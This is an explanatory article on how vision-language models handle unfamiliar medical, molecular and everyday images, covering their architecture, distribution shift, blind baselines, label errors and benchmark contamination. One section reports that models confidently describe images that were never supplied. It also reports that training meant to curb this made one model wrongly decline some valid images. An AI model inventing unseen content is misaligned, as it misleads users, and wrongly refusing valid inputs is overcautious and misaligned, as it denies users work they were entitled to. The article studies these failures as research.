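# How well vision-language models generalise to unfamiliar and specialised images

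## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a bird and ask what species it is. Researchers also call these systems multimodal large language models or large multimodal models. Commercial examples include GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of other models, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Gemma.

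Much of the training material for vision-language models comes from the web, which has far more photographs of dogs than microscope slides of lymph nodes. Generalisation is how well a model's accuracy holds up on images unlike those in its training. Xingxuan Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 20 datasets in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (CVPR 2025). The best models did well on everyday photographs, but most scored close to guessing on most of the medical and molecular images. Such failures could arise in any of several components, so it helps to know what each one does.

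### One chest X-ray, from pixels to words

MedGemma 1.5 is a medical model from Google with 4 billion parameters. It has the same architecture as Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model of 2025, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). For example, a user might give MedGemma a chest X-ray and ask which finding from a list the image shows.

Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 × 896 pixels. It then rescales the pixel values to between −1 and 1, as the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) specified for the model's first version. The model divides the resized image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this calculation for Gemma 3.

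The vision encoder, a network of about 400 million parameters, converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It has many successive layers, and each one updates the vector for every patch with information from the other patches. The vector for a patch at the base of the left lung therefore reflects the area around the patch as well as the patch's own 196 pixels. These vectors are the model's visual features.

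The connector, also called a projector, converts the image features into a form the language model can use. Here it averages each block of 4 × 4 neighbouring vectors, which leaves 256 vectors. It then multiplies each one by a matrix to match the vector length the language model uses, which *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports as 2,560 numbers. Each of the 256 vectors now represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a small nodule may share its vector with much healthy tissue.

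A tokeniser splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model puts the image and question vectors into one sequence. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the image vectors "soft tokens". They occupy positions in the sequence as text tokens do, but don't match any entry in the vocabulary.

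The language model uses this sequence to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary being the next one in the reply. The program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. At temperature 0, the setting Google used to evaluate MedGemma 1.5, the program always picks the most probable token. A rare word such as "atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung) may take several of these steps.

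Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole process as one composition of functions. With names in place of their Greek letters, it reads:

$$\text{VLM}(x, s) = \text{LM}(\text{FLAT}(\text{CONN}(\text{encoder}(x)), \text{text}(s)))$$

In the formula, *x* is the image and *s* is the question. Encoder(*x*) is the grid of visual features, which has 4,096 vectors for the X-ray. CONN is the connector, which converts these features into vectors of the length the language model uses and often reduces their number, here to 256. Text(*s*) is the sequence of vectors for the question's *N* tokens. FLAT joins the two sets end to end, giving 256 + *N* vectors, and LM is the language model, which outputs a probability for each possible next token.

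Connectors differ in how much they compress visual vectors. Of the three models that Li and colleagues examined, LLaVA passes on all 576 of its vectors, Qwen2.5-VL merges its vectors into 144, and Idefics2 reduces its vectors to 64.

Because the reply comes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₜ is a product:

$$p(a \mid x, s) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(a_i \mid \text{CONN}(\text{encoder}(x)), \text{text}(s), a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

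Training on images with questions and answers raises this probability for the correct answers. This training can update only part of the model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an existing encoder to a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters and trained only the connector, which has about 50 million. They note that most current models are trained by updating the encoder and the language model together. Either way, the link between a pattern of visual features and a word like "atelectasis" depends on training examples that pair them.

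Some recent models depart from this layout. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several layers of its encoder directly into several layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single matrix multiplication that turns raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into vectors for the language model, so the distinction between a weak encoder and a weak connector mostly doesn't apply to such a model.

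### Matching a caption, or writing a name

Gemma 3's encoder learned its features by a variant of the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They trained two encoders on them, one for images and one for text, to give each image and its caption similar vectors. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a batch of *N* image–caption pairs, training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairings and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Each of their batches held 32,768 pairs, which gave over a billion false pairings.

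CLIP can then classify images without any training on the categories in question. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector *w*ᵢ. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector *z*. *Knowledge-Aware Prompt Tuning for Generalizable Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the rule for the probability of category *i*:

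$$p(y = i \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, w_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(z, w_j)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.28 with a caption about pneumonia and 0.25 with one about a healthy chest. With τ at 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the gap of 0.03 gives odds of *e*³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of pneumonia, which is a probability of 95%.

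A vision-language model that shares CLIP's encoder has to write the category's name instead of making this comparison, and nothing in the architecture restricts it to the candidate names. It can produce a synonym, two names or a refusal, and a scoring program may count all of these as wrong, which is one way a model can score below chance.

The CVPR study's prompt appears in the study's first version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*. It asks what is in the image, lists the choices, and requests an answer, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the reasoning, in that order. The parts of a reply can contradict each other. Given a photograph of a red brick house, LLaVA answered "dog" with a confidence of 0.9, then explained that the house was the main subject of the picture. The explanation could not change the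 answer because the model had already generated the answer's tokens.

### What "out-of-distribution" means

Let *X* stand for an image and *Y* for its correct label. The joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) describes how often each combination of image and label occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data in this respect:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

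Test images are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training images. Chest X-rays provide examples of the main kinds of difference, though these examples involve ordinary image classifiers rather than vision-language models.

In a domain shift, the test images come from a different setting than the training images. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, treats each domain as a separate data distribution and uses the term "domain generalisation" for training and testing on domains that do not overlap. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this with hospitals as the domains in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They measured the probability that a detector ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A detector trained at Mount Sinai Hospital scored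 0.802 on new X-rays from the same hospital and 0.717 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

In a label shift, the categories look the same but occur in different proportions: *P*(*Y*) changes while *P*(*X* | *Y*) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease and then used during a winter outbreak. If an X-ray's appearance is 20 times as likely with pneumonia as without, the patient has a 2% chance of having the disease when the rate is 0.1%, but a 51% chance when the rate is 5%. A model that still assumes the 0.1% rate during the outbreak will therefore underestimate the risk and miss cases.

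A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an irrelevant feature of the image that holds in one dataset but fails in another. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the source hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 for pneumonia detection on the pooled data. A pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled data but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, where the hospital shortcut did not help.

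These forms overlap in practice. Moving from Mount Sinai to the NIH changes both the patients and the rate of disease. The correct label for the same image can also change over time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a hazy pattern that might count as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards.

All of this assumes that the training distribution is known, but outsiders do not know it for the best-known models. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* points out, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says little more than that the data include web documents, code, images and audio. A dataset of sketches was out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs, but it may not be for a model trained on a large part of the web. Zhang and colleagues themselves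 suggest that prior exposure may explain the high scores on common datasets.

Disclosing a model's training data only partly helps to establish whether a test set is unfamiliar to it. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists the model's added training data and uses "out of distribution" only for data that played no part in the model's development. Among the sources for its skin images, it cites the paper behind HAM10000, a collection of skin lesions that is also one of the CVPR study's test sets. A good score on HAM10000 from this model might therefore partly reflect familiarity with the data. Even a dataset that is wholly new to a model can closely resemble its training data.

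### Four ways to test or adapt a model

A zero-shot test gives a model an image and a question, with no worked examples and no further training for the task. A test can be zero-shot even if its images were in the model's training data.

In-context examples are labelled examples included in the prompt. A prompt might contain two X-rays, each with a question and its correct answer, followed by the X-ray that the user wants to classify. The examples don't change the model's parameters, and their effect lasts only while they are in the prompt. An experimenter can choose both the examples and the test images, and so can easily construct shifts between them. Zhang and colleagues define their domain, label and spurious-correlation shifts as differences between the in-context examples and the test images, rather than between training and test data.

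Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled data for the task. It changes some or all of the parameters, and the change persists.

A probe measures what information a model's features contain. The researcher passes labelled images through the frozen encoder, records the vector *z* for each, and trains a small classifier on those vectors. A linear probe computes a score *v*ₖ · *z* + *b*ₖ for each category *k*, learning only the weights *v*ₖ and the constants *b*ₖ, and picks the category with the highest score. If it labels new images correctly, the features hold the relevant information in a form that a very simple rule can extract, though the language model may not use that information. The probe also learns from labelled examples, which a zero-shot model doesn't receive, so a gap between their scores partly reflects this extra training. If the probe does poorly, the information may be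 missing, or it may be present in a form that no linear rule can recover.

### Three explanations and an argument by elimination

The CVPR study uses 20 datasets. Eleven contain synthetic images and everyday scenes, such as handwritten digits, cartoons and camera-trap pictures of wild animals. The other nine are specialised, five of them medical and four molecular. The 15 models tested include CLIP, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. All except CLIP, which is older, date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. The study's explanation of the failures can still be tested on newer models.

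Zhang and colleagues consider three explanations, each of which corresponds to a part of the formula. For example, an X-ray might show fluid around one lung, so that the correct answer is "effusion".

Under semantic misreading, the model misinterprets the question or the category names. For example, it might treat "effusion" as the name of something else. The error occurs in text(*s*) or in the layers of LM that process the question. If weak visual features are the cause, the error occurs in encoder(*x*), which produces much the same vectors whether or not there is fluid, and no later stage can restore the difference. Under mapping failure, which the study calls mapping deficiency, the vectors do differ and the model could define an effusion correctly if asked, but it does not connect the visual pattern to the word. This error occurs in CONN or in the way LM uses CONN's output. The study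 attributes it to a shortage of specialised training data.

The researchers tested for misreading by adding descriptions of each category to the prompt and checking whether models could answer questions about the prompt itself. They tested for weak features by training linear probes. They concluded that neither misreading nor weak features was the main obstacle, which left the mapping. They also cite gains from in-context examples on several datasets as support, since such examples show the model which images go with which words.

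This kind of argument depends on a complete list of alternatives, and this list is incomplete. A reference label may be wrong, or the image may not contain the answer, and in either case no component is at fault. More than one explanation can also be true, each accounting for some of the errors. And "mapping" covers everything between the encoder's output and the written answer, including the connector and every layer of the language model, so attributing errors to it narrows the search less than it seems to.

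The evidence against weak features is also less direct for some models. A probe needs access to a model's internal features, which the researchers had for CLIP and the encoders of open models but not for GPT-4 or Gemini. For those two, ruling out weak features requires assuming that their undisclosed encoders are at least as good as the ones probed.

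## What test scores can hide

Misreading, weak features and mapping failure can all explain a low score, but a score may not accurately reflect what a model recognises in an image. A model may give the right answer without using the image. It may also recognise the object but be marked wrong because its answer is in the wrong format or the reference label is incorrect.

### Answers found without the image

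The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that a bone is broken, and a rib is an obvious guess. Researchers measure how well a model can answer from such clues alone with a blind baseline, which is its accuracy on the same questions without the images.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first tested how models respond to missing images. Their Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates, but no images. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of replies that did neither, averaged over 60% across the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described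 heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the wording. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised it to 90% to 100% for most models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models. A student's test, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, found invented diagnoses only 18% of the time.

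Ordinary training does little to prevent this, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show. Training lowers a model's loss, which is the average of −log *p* for the correct answers. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images:

$$L_{\text{blind}} - L_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

If the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" in 95% of the training examples, the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the image is only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Using the image can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.29 bits per question. Training sets also lack questions with missing images, so training doesn't reward a model for reporting that an image is missing.

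Ahmed and colleagues added blank and mismatched images to the training data, paired with replies that decline to answer. Across ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors came from mismatched images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also led one model to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25% of valid images across four runs.

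### How much of a score comes from the text

Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical and three general, including two with videos. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

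They call this ratio, accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, the mirage score. It makes no allowance for lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scores 60% with images and 25% without has a mirage score of 25/60, or 0.42. Yet random guessing also gives 25%, so the text contributed nothing. Subtracting the chance level *c* from both accuracies corrects for this:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c} = \frac{25 - 25}{60 - 25} = 0$$

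Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to make this correction for three models on three benchmarks. In the last column below, chance is taken as 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have five answer options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
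| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
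| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The text helps in all nine cases, though less than the mirage scores suggest. The figures also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, accuracy without images was 32.1%, and images added 36.7 points.

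Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, use two differences instead of a ratio. Their Blind Gap is accuracy without the video minus chance, and their Visual Gain is accuracy with the video minus accuracy without it. On MM-AU, a set of questions about traffic accidents, four models averaged 53.3% without the video and 48.6% with it, where chance was 20%. Accuracy without the video was high partly because a single form of answer was correct 234 times. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) looks for such patterns by also hiding the question, so that models see only the answer options.

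Prompt wording also affects blind baselines, the scores models get without seeing the images. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model draws on extra hidden patterns when it proceeds as if an image were there. But their guessing prompt also required a written reason, which may have affected the result.

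One experiment tested how far text patterns alone could go by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier models in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. But the small model had trained on the benchmark's style of question, so its win doesn't show that the other models relied on the same clues.

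None of this shows that a model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot reveal whether a model is ignoring the image, and compares replies with and without the image as a proxy. Language habits can also override an image that is present, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) test separately in *V-FAT*.

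### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. They test every model under comparison without images and delete each question that any model answers correctly. They then test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions it can answer.

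With three models and without the optional step, B-Clean kept 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. Much of this loss would occur even if the text held no clues to the answers. If three models guess independently among four options, the probability that all three miss a given question is 0.75³, or 42%. B-Clean would therefore delete 58% of a benchmark that was impossible to answer without images, compared with the 75% it deleted from MMMU-Pro.

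Repeated attempts can separate lucky guesses from answers based on real clues. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model that wasn't shown the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 tasks all three times. When asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, the model answered correctly on the first attempt but changed its answer on the other two.

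Accuracy fell sharply on most of the cleaned benchmarks. GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below chance. This score doesn't show that the model made no use of the images, because the filter keeps only questions it got wrong from the text alone, so any remaining tendency to follow the text lowers its score. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using B-Clean only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. They also report that the ranking of models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but those changes depend on about 5 questions in MMMU-Pro and 10 in MedXpertQA-MM, so they could be due to chance.

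Korkut and colleagues object that B-Clean deletes questions for which the video is useful. They propose a score that combines how confidently text-only models answer a question with how much the video raises the probability of the correct answer. As evidence against B-Clean, they report that, after cleaning, Visual Gain on VRU-Accident, another traffic benchmark, is −10.65 points. That number appears to be an error, because it equals the video accuracy after cleaning minus the video accuracy before. By their own definition of Visual Gain, their other figures give about +31 points for B-Clean, more than the 25 points for their own method. The objection about lucky guesses still stands.

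Clues in the text matter less for the CVPR study. Within each dataset, every image comes with the same question and list of categories, so the text cannot give away the answer for a particular image. A model that could not see the images would do best by naming the most common category every time.

### Usable and unusable answers

The CVPR study has a different problem, which tends to make scores too low. Kosmos-2, one of its 15 models, scored 0.000 on 11 of the 20 datasets. Five of those had only two categories, where random guessing gives 0.500. To score zero by choosing the wrong category every time, a model would have to tell the two apart perfectly. Kosmos-2 far more likely gave answers that the scoring program could not match to either category. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy, so readers cannot separate wrong answers from unusable ones, and the zeros are almost no evidence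 of how well kosmos-2 recognised the images.

CLIP's low scores need another explanation, because CLIP always picks one of the captions it is given. On DrugOOD-Assay, where the task is to tell whether a drawn molecule is active, it scored 0.292. Four other models scored exactly 0.500, as they would by always giving the same answer if half the molecules were active. If the two categories are equally common, 0.292 is too low to be bad luck, because even on only 200 images it would be almost six standard deviations below chance.

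Reversing each of CLIP's answers would give a score of 0.708, higher than the best actual score on that dataset in the same round of tests, LLaVA's 0.623. CLIP's choices therefore appear to contain information about the categories, but with the labels reversed. Either CLIP links the captions to the wrong molecules, or the researchers' code swapped the labels. CLIP also scored 0.000 on a chest X-ray dataset with four categories, which makes a coding error more plausible. A below-chance score is a reason to check the scoring before blaming the visual features.

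*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models give unusable answers. It used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and each prompt listed all 1,000 category names and asked for one of them. InternVL3.5 gave an answer outside the list 0.9% of the time, GPT-4o 5.3%, Qwen3-VL 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision 26.8%. Such an answer can still be reasonable. For example, Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge" for a photograph in the category "suspension bridge".

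Kisel and colleagues recovered some of these answers by turning each one into a vector with a text encoder and choosing the category name with the nearest vector. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. When they dropped the list, let the model answer freely and matched its answers in the same way, accuracy reached 62.0%. The images and the model were the same throughout. However, the matching found the right category for only 39% of Qwen3-VL's stray answers.

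Multiple-choice questions avoid stray answers but can make a task too easy. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random and 90.7% when they were ones that classifiers often confuse with the right answer. It scored 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names. The number of options affects newer models as well. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On questions from four benchmarks, accuracy was 18 to 26 points lower with the original options than with only two.

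### Unbalanced categories

Beating chance is often too low a standard. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be right 98.8% of the time. That figure is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy from always naming the most common category. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy for each category. The same program gets 100% of the X-rays without pneumonia right and 0% of those with it, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

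Zhang and colleagues list a random-guessing score for each dataset but no majority-class baseline. On the four-category X-ray dataset, random guessing gives 0.250 and BLIP-2 scored 0.333. If a third of the images belong to one category, BLIP-2 could have got that score without recognising anything, by giving that category as its answer every time. The random-guessing scores are not always reliable either. For iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the study lists 0.091, which corresponds to 11 categories. But the text gives 206 categories, for which random guessing would score 0.005.

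### Wrong labels

A correct answer counts as an error when the reference label is wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the images show objects from several categories, though each original label names only one.

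The new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, and Qwen3-VL's from 71.0% to 77.0%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of the improvement comes from a more lenient rule, which now accepts the name of any object in the image. But the old labels also favoured classifiers that had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns. On 2,763 images whose single correct category differs from the old label, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%.

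The new labels may have their own bias. Annotators could see suggestions from several models, including vision-language models in the final checks, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators. In an earlier round, Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to review difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside another, about half the time.

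Label errors also affect tests of distribution shift, because many of these reuse ImageNet's categories. Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and a CLIP-style model agreed, and counted how often the label disagreed with both. This happened for 13.4% of such images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, compared with 4.7% in ImageNet itself under the new labels. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, which would mean at least 2,861 mislabelled images among 50,889. This estimate is too high if the two models are more likely to make the same mistake on a drawing than on a photograph.

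### Test images in the training data

A model's training data may include the test questions or images, which researchers call contamination. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks in the MIRAGE study, takes its images from MedPix, a free online database of medical cases. Training data collected from the web could include both a scan from MedPix and its diagnosis.

On two other benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the dataset, a sign that the model was already familiar with it. The model may have memorised specific questions, or only learned what answers in that dataset tend to look like. The researchers' small text-only model shows that learning such patterns can be enough to score well without images. Its developers released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its original training is unlikely to have included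 the test questions.

A blind baseline, which gives the model only the text of a question, can detect memorised questions but not memorised images, because the model needs the image to recall the label. This matters for the CVPR study, where the question is always the same and only the image could trigger a memory. New labels offer some protection. Kisel and colleagues tested models before publishing their new labels, so no model could have memorised them, but the photographs date from 2012 and had been public for years. Private test sets, such as ReXVQA's, offer better protection.

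## Synthetic images and shifts in everyday photographs

The CVPR study includes 11 datasets of synthetic images and everyday scenes. Each varies something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the colour of a digit, the style of a drawing or the location of a camera.

### Scores on the eleven datasets

Three of the datasets are artificial. Coloured MNIST has handwritten digits in arbitrary colours, such as a green 7. Rotated MNIST has digits turned at an angle, such as a 4 lying almost on its side. SVIRO has computer renderings of the back seat of a car, and the model has to identify what is on the seat, such as a baby in a child seat.

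Three other datasets mix photographs with artwork. PACS covers seven categories in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a test image might be a pencil drawing of a giraffe. DomainNet has 345 categories and includes clip art and quick doodles, such as a bicycle drawn in a few lines. OfficeHome shows household and office objects, such as a clip-art desk lamp.

The remaining five contain only photographs. NICO++ varies the setting, with dogs on grass, on rocks or in water. VLCS combines four older photo collections. TerraInc and iWildCam come from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. A typical image might show half a coyote at the edge of a dark frame. Fmow has satellite images, and the model has to classify each site by its use, for example as an airport or a stadium.

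The table gives the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report for four of their 15 models, alongside the best result they found in earlier work.

| Dataset | Chance | Claude 3 | Qwen2-VL | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.100 | 0.704 | 0.325 | 0.772 | 0.880 | 0.721 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.100 | 0.654 | 0.403 | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| SVIRO | 0.333 | 0.483 | 0.802 | 0.732 | 0.883 | 0.920 |
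| PACS | 0.143 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| DomainNet | 0.003 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.655 |
| OfficeHome | 0.015 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.870 | 0.923 | 0.906 |
| NICO++ | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.934 | 0.885 |
| VLCS | 0.200 | 0.831 | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| TerraInc | 0.143 | 0.519 | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| iWildCam | 0.091 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.748 | 0.343 |
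| Fmow | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.340 | 0.232 | 0.312 | 0.380 |

Eleven of the 15 models scored above 0.94 on PACS, so it no longer distinguishes well between strong models. Gemini 1.5 beat the earlier best score on six of the eleven datasets. It scored lowest on satellite images, at 0.312. Qwen2-VL scored highest of the models on those images but was still below the earlier best of 0.380.

Some of the study's other figures don't match this table. Its text gives Gemini 68.2% on iWildCam, apparently from an older version of the study. The study also reports an average of 0.526 for Qwen2-VL, but the model's eleven scores average 0.661, which would put it third among the 15 models instead of eighth.

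Gemini's 0.748 on iWildCam is more than double the earlier best of 0.343, but the comparison is doubtful. The study credits the 0.343 to the paper that introduced LLaVA, a model that scored 0.054 in the same test, so the citation is probably a mistake. The 0.343 also looks more like a macro F1, a measure that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, than an accuracy. In WILDS, which includes a version of iWildCam, an ordinary classifier identified about 72% of the images from new locations correctly, but its macro F1 was only about 0.31. The models in the study also had an easier task if they chose among only 11 species instead of 206.

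The earlier best score on coloured digits isn't comparable either. The standard version of that test has two categories and deliberately mislabels a quarter of the images, so no method can be expected to score above 0.75. A chance level of 0.100, however, implies ten categories.

Fmow's chance level of 0.116 also looks wrong. Guessing gives 0.125 with eight categories and 0.111 with nine, so no number of categories gives 0.116. In WILDS, Fmow has 62 categories, which puts chance at 0.016. Claude 3's score of 0.116 would then be about seven times chance rather than equal to it.

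GPT-4's low score on VLCS is also suspicious. It scored only 0.531 on five common categories, including dogs and cars, while LLaVA scored 0.975. GPT-4 can name most of DomainNet's 345 categories, so it can surely recognise a dog. Its VLCS score may be low because some of its answers were unusable, or because some VLCS photographs show several of the categories at once, such as a person on a chair, but have only one label.

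### Had the models already seen these styles?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data for GPT-4 and Gemini included images in these styles. Outsiders can't check this, but they can check the data for models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images and captions from the web.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. With a strict threshold, the classifiers identified 7.9% of the deduplicated collection as renditions, or about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With a looser threshold, the shares were 13.9% for LAION and 1.2% for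 ImageNet.

They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images that the classifiers judged to be natural. These models did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP models usually do. Earlier work had found that CLIP still did well on such test sets after researchers removed near-copies of the test images from its training data, so memorised test images don't explain the difference. The cleaned data still contained at least 6.4% renditions, so exposure to the general style seems to help even when the particular drawings are new.

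If the training data of the larger models resemble LAION, this supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion for PACS, DomainNet and OfficeHome. The suggestion explains the SVIRO results less well. Renderings of car interiors are presumably rare on the web, yet Gemini scored 0.883 and CogVLM, an open model, scored 0.930. SVIRO has only three categories, and people and child seats are familiar objects, so a model may not need to be familiar with the rendering style.

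### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers used to test robustness by adding blur, noise or compression to photographs, as in the 2019 benchmark ImageNet-C. Images with these flaws are common online. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found examples in LAION by searching for the names of the distortions. They therefore designed six stranger ones:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
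- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

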